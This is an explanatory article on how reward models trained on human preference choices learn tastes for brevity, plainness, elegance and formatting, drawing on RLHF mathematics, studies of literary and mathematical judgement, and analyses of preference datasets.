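# What reward models trained on human preferences learn about elegance and simplicity

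## How a reward model learns a taste from choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as an answer, a story or a piece of code, and returns a single number. To train it, developers have people choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt, then adjust the network until its numbers tend to rank outputs the way people did. Developers then use the number to steer the training of language models (systems that produce text one word or word-piece at a time) and to compare finished ones. The whole procedure, from collecting choices to retraining the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

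This procedure is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to define good writing, which nobody can do precisely enough for a computer to optimise. But the reward model can learn any regularity in people's choices, including a preference for long answers or bullet points. Whether it learns a taste for elegance or simplicity depends partly on what people choose and partly on how training turns those choices into scores.

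### Collecting the choices

Judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can usually say which of two is better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as chosen by the rater and the other as rejected.

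There are several ways to collect pairs. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a research interface in which the rater converses with a model and picks between two candidate replies, chat products that occasionally show a user two replies side by side, and a public comparison site that allows ties. On some interfaces, raters also score how much better one output is, using a five-point scale or an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. For InstructGPT, the early instruction-following model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters instead ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

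Much of this detail is lost before training. Developers commonly reduce a graded judgement to a binary label, chosen or rejected, and the rater's reason usually goes unrecorded. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so both outputs may be wrong. Likewise, if neither output is elegant, the rater cannot choose an elegant one.

### From choices to scores

The bridge from comparisons to numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength, and suppose that item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the form that reward models use by writing each strength as e raised to a score, which lets the score be any number, positive or negative:

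P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3.7 means nothing by itself. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero.

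To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number at the end of the text. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the two outputs have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen output is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2. The objective has no other terms, such as for truth, clarity or length, so the reward model can learn to reward any property of the text that helps it score chosen outputs above rejected ones. Some developers have also tried to train on the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta used a version of the loss that required a wider gap for strongly preferred answers, but it dropped this for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the gains shrank at scale.

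The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. It assumes that every output for a prompt can be placed on a single scale, which matters for questions of taste. Suppose raters favour a terse answer over a plain one, the plain one over an ornate one, and the ornate one over the terse one. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so training will settle on a compromise. Lambert notes that human preferences can form such cycles when the outputs are complex.

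### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. In rejection sampling, developers also collect the top-scoring outputs for many prompts and train the language model to imitate them.

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, which is then called the policy, writes answers, receives their scores and shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Left alone, it could drift into strange text on which the scores mean little, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, write the quantity to maximise as

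score(x, y) − β · log[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits the damage from a flawed score without repairing the score, and heavy optimisation can still lower the quality of what the policy writes.

Developers also use a reward model's scores to compare two systems, by counting how often one system's answers score higher than the other's, and to filter or label new training data. Later reward models trained on that data can pick up the first model's tendencies.

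A scalar reward model is a network that returns a number for each output. The machinery above describes this type, and most of the measurements in the literature on style concern it. A generative reward model is also trained to evaluate outputs, but it writes out reasoning before its verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model with no special training for the job, which a user prompts to compare two answers and name the better one. These terms are not settled. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also uses "generative" for LLM judges, and it adds a category called implicit reward models. These are policies that developers train directly on preference pairs, and a score can be recovered afterwards by comparing the trained policy with its starting model. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, generative models and LLM judges tend to do worse than scalar models on tests built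 for reward models, though they are cheaper to set up.

A scalar reward model's taste comes from its preference pairs and the language model it was built on. An LLM judge gets its taste from its general training, and the wording of its instructions can shift that taste. Because these sources differ, a finding about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

### Brevity, plainness, elegance and formatting

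People use "simple" for several virtues, and a reward model could favour one while penalising another. Here, brevity means using few words or symbols. Plainness means ease of reading through familiar words, short sentences and no needless jargon. Elegance means achieving a lot with few, well-suited means, as competent judges of the form see it. Formatting means visible structure such as headings, bold type and lists.

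Here are four answers to the question "Why do the odd numbers 1 + 3 + 5 + … always add up to a perfect square?" Each leans towards one of these features.

| Feature | Answer |
|---|---|
| Brevity | By induction: n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². |
| Plainness | Start with 1, which is 1 × 1. Add the next odd number, 3, and you get 4, which is 2 × 2. Add 5 and you get 9, which is 3 × 3. To get from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4 you need 3 more and then 4 more. That makes 7, the next odd number. From 4 × 4 to 5 × 5 you need 4 more and then 5 more. That makes 9, the odd number after 7. It goes on like that. |
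| Elegance | Take a square of dots and wrap an L-shaped border around two of its sides. The border always needs the next odd number of dots, and the result is the next square. |
| Formatting | **Sum of odd numbers** • 1 = 1² • 1 + 3 = 2² • 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² • **Result:** the first n odd numbers add up to n² |

The one-line proof is by far the shortest, but it is nearly useless to anyone who hasn't learned induction. The plain answer requires only addition and multiplication, but it is the longest of the four, and a mathematician may find it plodding. The picture of the dots replaces the algebra and shows why the claim is true. However, it is several times longer than the proof, and a reader who can't picture the border would do better with the plain answer. The formatted answer looks the tidiest, but it only checks three cases and repeats the claim, without explaining why it is true.

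People can dispute these labels, and disputes about elegance are hard to settle. Someone fluent in algebra could reasonably call the induction the elegant answer. A program can count words and detect bullet points, and readability formulas can roughly measure plainness, but judging elegance requires knowledge of the form. This is one reason research on reward models has produced far more findings about length and lists than about elegance.

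The right amount of a quality such as brevity depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of a summary and a piece of creative writing. Both can be too short or too long, but the best summary is more concise than the best story. A score that credited brevity at one fixed rate would be wrong for at least one of them. The reward model must also combine every quality into a single score. If a brief answer and a clear one receive the same score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the two qualities offset each other or the model registered neither.

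### How a mild tendency becomes a fixed rule

Suppose raters see many pairs of answers with the same content, one written as a list and the other as prose, and they pick the list 65.5% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found this rate in a sample of training pairs in which only one answer had list-like structure, though those answers also differed in other ways. The paper describes the choices as human, but the sample came from the Skywork collection, and in the edition that Liu and colleagues describe, people labeled only about 17% of the 81,973 pairs. GPT-4 and another reward model labeled the rest. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2, whose mix may differ somewhat. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who made the choices.

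If the network can tell list from prose and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed rate. So σ(gap) = 0.655, and

gap = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive the general result that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arose, the gap between two scores is the inverse sigmoid of the choice rate.

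A gap of 0.64 accurately records the raters' mild preference for lists, but a developer who uses the score to pick a winner exaggerates that preference. Over 1,000 such pairs, the raters chose the list 655 times, while a rule that takes the higher score chooses it every time. That rule is also the most accurate one available. It agrees with the raters in 65.5% of cases, whereas a rule that chose the list at random 65.5% of the time would agree in only about 55%. Anyone who grades reward models by their accuracy therefore has no reason to object to always taking the higher score.

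Picking from a larger set strengthens the effect. Suppose a language model writes lists a fifth of the time, and a developer draws sixteen answers of equal content and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores lists higher when content is equal, about 97% of the published answers will be lists, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen is a list.

In reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on β. By a standard result, the best possible policy under the penalised objective multiplies the starting odds of a list by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, a model that began with lists in 20% of its answers would end with them in 32%. With β = 0.05, the value Shen and colleagues used, the multiplier is roughly 370,000 and almost every answer would contain a list. Actual training stops short of that optimum, and Shen and colleagues also normalised and clipped their scores,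 so this figure is only illustrative. Still, the same gap of 0.64 can produce a slight lean towards lists or almost eliminate prose, and the raters did not decide which.

When the contents differ, the gap still counts against the prose answer. Suppose raters would pick the prose answer's content 60% of the time if both answers had the same format. That gives prose an advantage of 0.41 for content. If the two effects add, the list still scores 0.24 higher and wins every time. Prose wins only if raters would choose its content more than 65.5% of the time.

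A choice rate also doesn't show how preferences vary among raters. Every rater might slightly prefer lists, or about two thirds might always choose them while the rest always reject them. Either case would produce 65.5% and the same gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a policy tuned to such an average may serve some groups of users badly. In this example, those would be the people who dislike lists.

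### How length can stand in for completeness

In the list example, raters favoured the feature that the model learned to reward. A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that raters never cared about, because it tends to appear alongside one they did care about.

Suppose raters care only about completeness and choose a complete answer over an incomplete one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. Covering more ground usually takes more words, so the complete answer is also the longer one in 900 of 1,000 training pairs. A model that always preferred the longer answer would agree with the raters on about 805 pairs, while a model that detected completeness perfectly would agree on about 881. The length rule does almost as well, and the evidence against it comes from the 100 pairs where the complete answer is shorter.

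A better network would surely use both cues, but completeness is harder to detect than length because it requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Suppose the network identifies the complete answer correctly four times in five, with errors unrelated to length. The two cues then disagree in 260 of the 1,000 pairs. The longer answer is the complete one in 180 of those and not in the other 80, so the network that best predicts the raters' choices will favor the longer answer whenever the cues conflict. Given what the network can detect, crediting length is the right way to predict these choices, not a flaw in the training. It goes wrong only when someone treats the prediction as a measure of quality. Given two equally complete answers, that network will tend to score the padded one higher.

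Shen and colleagues reported an early sign of something similar. They scored 4,000 outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that longer outputs tended to score higher. The longer outputs might also have been better, so this correlation does not show that the model rewards length itself. A sharper test is to change only the length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the requirement in causal terms, saying that changing a feature that does not affect the true reward should not change the predicted reward. For example, making a solution to a mathematics problem longer without improving it should not raise its score.

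Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm from entangled features in an experiment with two other qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following. They took answers already rated for both and computed preferences from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on pairs with a negative correlation.

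| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column barely changes, so a developer who tests a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source, as is usual, would hardly notice the problem. The right-hand column drops by almost seven points. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the two qualities correlate at 0.63 in the full dataset.

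The same paper uses completeness and conciseness as a hypothetical example of features that are hard to separate, because answers with both are rare. Elegant answers are among these rare ones, since they achieve much with little. The reward model therefore scores them largely by extrapolating from answers that were long and complete or short and incomplete.

A reward model can similarly learn to undervalue plain language because of who asks which questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask a model specialised questions, get answers full of technical terms and like them. Lay users ask different questions and see different answers. A reward model trained on both groups' choices, with no record of who made them, might reward jargon in general, even though no lay user asked for it.

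More comparisons of the same kind do little to help a reward model that has learned a false cue. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which studied robot tasks rather than text, found that standard reward models improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000. The paper attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the same false cue. Its own method, which also used stated reasons for the choices, continued to improve.

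To distinguish completeness from length, a reward model needs training pairs in which the two don't vary together, such as a short complete answer and a long incomplete one, a complete and an incomplete answer of equal length, or two equally complete answers of different lengths. Ordinary collection produces few of these, so someone has to make them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. For each question, the language model lists the qualities that ought to matter, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. These rewrites often change the length too, so the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which neither answer helps with, and labels them a tie. A tie label pulls the predicted probability towards 50% and the gap between the scores towards zero, so the remaining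 differences between the answers, including length, stop raising the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose by up to 5.4%.

The method depends on a judgement about which features count as quality. Srivastava and colleagues treat length, formatting and style as incidental, which is reasonable for a factual question but doubtful for a poem or a proof. Labelling a short answer and a long one a tie because they are equally complete treats concision as having no value. To learn how much people value concision, a developer would have to show raters both answers and use their choices to set the difference in reward.

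## What people mean by elegance and simplicity, and what they choose

Experiments on human readers, most of them unrelated to reward models, suggest that "simple" and "elegant" mean different things to people, and that trained and untrained readers can prefer opposite versions of the same passage.

### Expert and lay readers of literary prose

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared passages by trained writers with passages by language models. The 28 writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programmes, imitated 50 acclaimed authors such as Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the passage to write. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages of 200 to 450 words.

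With in-context prompting, three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers. With fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and Dhillon first trained GPT-4o further on the books of the author it would imitate. Doing this for 30 living authors produced another 90 pairs of human and AI passages.

The writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The researchers recruited 131 college-educated people from the US and UK as lay judges through Prolific, an online research panel. The judges didn't know whether a person or a machine had written a passage. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided which passage was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer in style to the author's original.

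| Judges | Condition | Human passage better written | Human passage closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | In-context prompting | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Lay | In-context prompting | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Expert | Fine-tuning | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Lay | Fine-tuning | 31.1% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred the human passages to those of the prompted models. Lay judges chose the human passage as better written in 66 of 150 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but in their results section they report no clear preference, which is more accurate. Both groups favoured the AI passages after the models were fine-tuned.

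Fine-tuning changed experts' judgments far more than lay readers'. Prompted GPT-4o won 12% of the writing-quality comparisons judged by experts. After fine-tuning, it won about five times as many, while its results with lay judges did not change significantly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and excess ornament that experts disliked. If so, those faults had not bothered lay readers much. Newer models may do better with experts than the prompted models of 2024 did, so the gap between experts and lay readers is more informative here than the 82.7% itself.

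The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. Lay judges tended to praise passages as flowing well, clear and concise, or easy to follow, and they described emotional effects in general terms. One of them, comparing imitations of David Foster Wallace, complained about unbearably long sentences, although Wallace is famous for his long sentences. Experts wrote longer justifications, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted the passages more often. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images.

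Sometimes one group praised a feature that the other criticized. In one pair of passages, the first described an internet-addicted character named Kant in the slang of people like him. An expert liked the slang because it conveyed the character's voice. A lay judge comparing the same pair had to reread that passage and preferred the other for its simple language.

The experts did not generally prefer longer or more ornate writing. In an imitation of Annie Ernaux, the narrator watches a wealthy girl eating and remarks that she didn't know then what yogurt was. Two experts preferred this passage because it left the class difference unstated, while the rival passage spelled it out repeatedly. But two experts also preferred the more colourful of two passages about race. One of them contrasted its mention of a thirteen-year-old shot by a police officer with the rival's shorter list, "police brutality,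 discrimination, violence", which the judge found generic.

Those verdicts fit the idea of elegance as means that suit their purpose better than they fit brevity or plainness. However, the researchers asked about writing quality, not elegance. Both humans and models wrote to a target length, so the results can't show how much either group values brevity. Lay judges who called a passage concise were probably responding more to its directness than to its word count.

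### Elegance and simplicity in mathematical proofs

Mathematicians provide more direct evidence about elegance because they routinely use the word when judging proofs. Many link it to simplicity. Michael Atiyah, for example, held that elegance was "more or less synonymous with simplicity".

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. They rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, if mathematicians who call their proof dense also tend to call it difficult, the method treats both words as signs of one underlying quality.

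The researchers found four qualities, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth group contained adjectives that participants rarely found accurate, such as "crude" and "careless". "Elegant" and "beautiful" belonged to the aesthetics group, along with "ingenious" and "profound". "Simple" belonged to the intricacy group, as the opposite of "dense" and "difficult".

Correlations between individual words showed the same pattern. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rank the proofs in the same order, and 0 means they have no consistent tendency to rise or fall together.

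| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| clear | 0.27 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| difficult | 0.08 |

"Beautiful" and "elegant" had the highest correlation of any pair of the 80 adjectives. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was only 0.15, so how simple a mathematician found a proof barely predicts how elegant they found it. "Efficient", perhaps the closest word in the table to achieving a lot with few means, correlated moderately with beauty. The correlation between beauty and "minimal", the closest word to brevity, was too weak to distinguish from zero.

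Inglis and Aberdein argue that some simple proofs are beautiful and others dull because simplicity and beauty are independent. Another possible explanation is that "simple" can either praise a breakthrough or belittle a routine result, and the two uses might cancel out in the ratings. Inglis and Aberdein see no need to suppose a second meaning, but the ratings can't fully settle the question because participants never explained what they meant by "simple". The correlations could also miss a curved relationship. If mathematicians most admired moderately simple proofs, and liked both trivial and complicated ones less, the correlation could still be close to zero.

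Johnson and Steinerberger also distinguished elegance from simplicity in a study whose participants rated paintings and mathematical arguments on overall beauty and on nine qualities, including simplicity, clarity and elegance. Elegance was the best predictor of beauty for both the paintings and the arguments, according to Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art*.

Plainness was a poor predictor of elegance among these mathematicians, who could find a difficult proof elegant and an easy one dull. Rewarding short or plain answers may therefore fail to teach a reward model elegance.

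### Plain words and confident wording

Plain wording also appeals to readers, though it can't replace elegance. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". Fluent statements tend to seem truer and more likeable, which suggests that readers would favour plain wording even when they aren't asked about it.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether the tactic worked. In his first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original text, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one,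 with its longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus.

Oppenheimer combined each decision with the student's confidence on a scale from −7, a confident rejection, to 7, a confident acceptance. The originals averaged 0.67, the moderately altered versions −0.17 and the heavily altered ones −2.1. But a thesaurus can introduce words that don't quite fit, so readers may have marked the altered versions down for clumsy wording. To test this, Oppenheimer took a jargon-heavy abstract from a sociology dissertation and replaced its long words with short synonyms. Readers of this version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. If mechanical substitution were the problem, the simplified version should have scored lower.

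In another experiment, 39 students read one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who knew that Descartes had written it rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 after reading the plainer translation and 5.6 after the more complex one. Without his name, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. Knowing the author was Descartes raised the ratings but did not make readers more tolerant of difficult prose.

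The statistical support for these results is weaker than Oppenheimer's description suggests. He reports the difference in the admissions experiment as significant at the 5% level, but for the published statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, chance alone would produce differences this large about 9% of the time. The figure is about 6% for the Descartes result and almost exactly 5% for the sociology result. A separate correlation between complexity and admission ratings is significant at the 5% level, and all three experiments found effects in the same direction. Together they make a reasonable case that needless long words hurt a writer, but they don't show precisely how much. They mainly concern vocabulary, though the two Descartes translations also differed in grammatical construction. Oppenheimer did not set out to vary the length or structure of the argument.

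Confident wording can also alter judgements, and this matters more for reward models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to vary the assertiveness and complexity of their wording, then had people mark errors in the answers. Raters tended to overlook factual errors in assertive answers. The models in that study are now several generations old, and current ones may make fewer or subtler errors. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a rater's accuracy score is independent of tone. Collecting a separate score for style would not remove the effect, because the wording affects the accuracy score itself.

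### When people prefer simpler explanations

An explanation can be simple in its structure as well as its wording. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2006) measured simplicity by counting causes. If one disease would explain all of a patient's symptoms as well as a combination of two others would, the single disease is the simpler explanation. It is often the more probable one too, because the alternative requires the patient to have two diseases at once.

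Lombrozo ran four experiments, some of which set simplicity against probability. In simulated medical diagnoses, participants would not accept the more complex explanation unless the prior odds favoured it by a factor of at least four. Someone who cared only about probability would have accepted it as soon as the odds favoured it at all. A bias towards simplicity also distorted participants' memory of how common the diseases were, so that those who had it recalled the simpler explanation as more probable than it was.

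Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared two measures of an explanation's simplicity, the number of causes it includes and the number it leaves unexplained. Suppose a cellar is wet and the lights are out. One explanation is that a pipe burst and the water blew the fuses. Another is that a pipe burst and the fuses happened to fail on their own. Both include a burst pipe and blown fuses, but the first leaves only the burst pipe unexplained. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes rather than the total number. Evidence about probability weakened this preference but did not eliminate it.

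This is closer to elegance than a preference for short texts is, because one cause explains what would otherwise take two. Further experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues strengthen the connection. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, 2,820 people across seven preregistered experiments learned of simple and complex ways to produce an outcome. They judged how appealing each was, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a way to bring it about, and their preferences were similar in both cases. Friedman and colleagues conclude that people may like simple explanations because they like achieving goals efficiently.

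The preference has limits, however. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults read one simple and one complex explanation. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when two causes would jointly produce a single effect, and it reversed under a different causal structure. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) proposed that people sometimes think a complex event needs a complex explanation. The complex explanation is also sometimes correct. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* gives the example of behaviour that depends on both genes and environment, where an explanation that named only one would be simpler but wrong.

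None of these experiments measures a preference for short explanations. The number of causes in an explanation doesn't determine its length, since a single sentence can list five. A reward model that simply favoured short explanations would often fail to reward the property that people in these experiments liked.

### Why people's reasons can mislead

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so asking raters what they value is not necessarily more reliable than inferring it from their choices. Mathematicians often praise simplicity when they speak about beauty in general, but the mathematicians who rated particular proofs showed almost no preference for it. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that memory may explain the difference. Simple sentences are easier to remember, and the same may be true of proofs. If so, a mathematician who tries to think of beautiful proofs would recall mostly simple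 ones and conclude that simplicity makes them beautiful.

They also describe a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants didn't notice the swap about three quarters of the time. They often gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down, such as liking the earrings in the picture, which can't have been why they made the original choice.

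The literary judges had similar doubts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers a few weeks later and showed them pairs in which they or other judges had preferred AI prose. One writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", and worried about having passed over more original work because it was harder to read. That sounds much like the reasons lay judges gave. But this account is also a stated reason, and embarrassment may have influenced it, because the writer gave it after learning that a machine had written the preferred passages.

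Some of the reasons people give for their choices are real. Two experts separately quoted the same image to explain why they made the same choice about an imitation of Cheryl Strayed, so both were probably responding to something in the text. The robot-learning method in the previous section also benefited from people's reasons for their choices. Reasons may be most trustworthy when they cite something specific that another reader can check. "I chose it because it was clearer" is hard to test unless someone makes the passage less clear and asks the person to choose again.

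### How far judges agree

Agreement among judges matters because training combines many people's choices into one score. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured it with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On writing quality, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts, which is moderate to substantial agreement, and between 0.07 and 0.22 for lay judges.

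A majority vote hides this difference. Five lay judges always produce a winner, even if they vote three to two and another five would have reversed the result. Low agreement could mean that the judges chose carelessly or that they had firm but different tastes, and kappa can't show which. Either way, a reward model trained on their choices would receive a weak signal about quality.

The experts may have agreed because they had similar training, rather than because they had found the better passage. Some said in interviews that creative-writing programmes push students towards a particular way of writing, and one remarked that students arrive having read "all the same books". A panel of romance novelists or newspaper editors might have agreed just as much but chosen different passages.

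Shared training does not guarantee agreement either. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof that *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs chosen for their beauty, calls "simply the best". The proof shows that for any finite set of points in a plane, not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. It pairs each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line, and picks the pair with the shortest distance between point and line. If that line contained a third point, another such line would pass even closer to one of the points, which contradicts the choice.

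The mathematicians were far less united. On an aesthetic scale, 60.4% rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% above it. Neither their research area nor their career stage predicted their ratings. A statistical grouping of the responses produced three clusters. Aesthetic ratings were high in one cluster and low in the other two, but average intricacy ratings were low in all three, so the mathematicians mostly saw the proof as simple but disagreed about whether it was beautiful.

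These ratings cover only one proof, and the scale is an imperfect measure of elegance because it combines "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking" but omits "elegant" and "beautiful". Someone could reasonably find a half-page argument elegant without finding it profound. Even so, the spread of opinion is a reason not to treat one expert's label as the correct answer.

When mathematicians do agree that a proof is elegant, they may partly be following earlier readers who praised it. In a later experiment, reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tended to move towards those of others.

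## What the preference datasets reward

Reward models learn from records of which of two answers people chose, and researchers can analyse those records directly. They usually use regression to estimate how strongly each of several features predicts the choice. Researchers have learned a lot this way about formatting and detail, much less about plainness, and almost nothing about elegance.

### How a regression separates one feature from another

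An analyst first describes every answer by its features, such as its word count and whether it contains a list. Next, the analyst takes the difference between the two answers in each pair, so that whatever they share cancels out. The last step is to fit an equation that predicts the choices from the differences:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β · difference in feature + γ · difference in length)

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model, α captures any habit of picking the answer in position A, β is the weight of the feature and γ is the weight of length. Suppose answer A has a list, answer B doesn't, and A is 60 words longer. If β is 0.5, γ is 0.005 per word and α is zero, A has a 69% chance of winning. If the answers were equally long, the chance would be 62%. An analyst who left length out of the equation would attribute A's whole advantage to the list.

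The analyst has to choose the features in advance, and may miss one that matters. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had software find them instead. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using about four features from a fixed set of 32. GPT-5 read pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described the difference in a short phrase. A smaller model checked each phrase against 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept those that matched well enough. Finally, they ran the regression, controlling for the difference in word count.

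They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data, to see how much of the predictable part of people's choices this short list of describable features explains. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over chance. The figure was 93% for votes from the website Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic.

### Formatting and detail in seven datasets

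Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. In Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two models' replies. PRISM and Community Alignment record the choices of recruited participants who discussed values with language models. HH-RLHF covers helpful and harmless replies, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) treats the Reddit comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. Tulu 3 is a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI assembled to train its own models.

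The table shows some of the style features. The third column gives the change in the predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held fixed. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature appears.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Terse response | +5 | 9% |
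| Community Alignment | Prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed response | +2 | 25% |
| PRISM | No lists or step-by-step instructions | +5 | 16% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief reply without explanation | −28 | 16% |
| Tulu 3 | Structured response, such as lists or steps | +27 | 23% |
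| Tulu 3 | Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. In the Arena data, for example, only seven of the 22 features were statistically significant.

Formatting had the largest positive effect in Chatbot Arena, and prose had the largest negative effect in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues write that people consistently preferred structured formatting across datasets, but their full results support this less well for PRISM, where answers without lists did slightly better, and for HH-RLHF, where none of the 24 features concerns formatting.

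In the two Reddit results, concise advice and long explanations both gained about 30 points, but this provides little evidence about brevity itself. The regression already accounts for word count, so neither feature can simply mean that a comment is short or long. "Concise" probably picks out comments that get to the point, and "long" those that go into detail. A comment can do both, so the results don't contradict each other.

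Raters within a dataset also had different tastes, which an average choice rate doesn't show. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each rater. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. On average they strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference also varied with age, gender and education.

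Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices. One, who had asked about a bike tour, wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". An LLM judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in the response pair, compared with 33.3% when the features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

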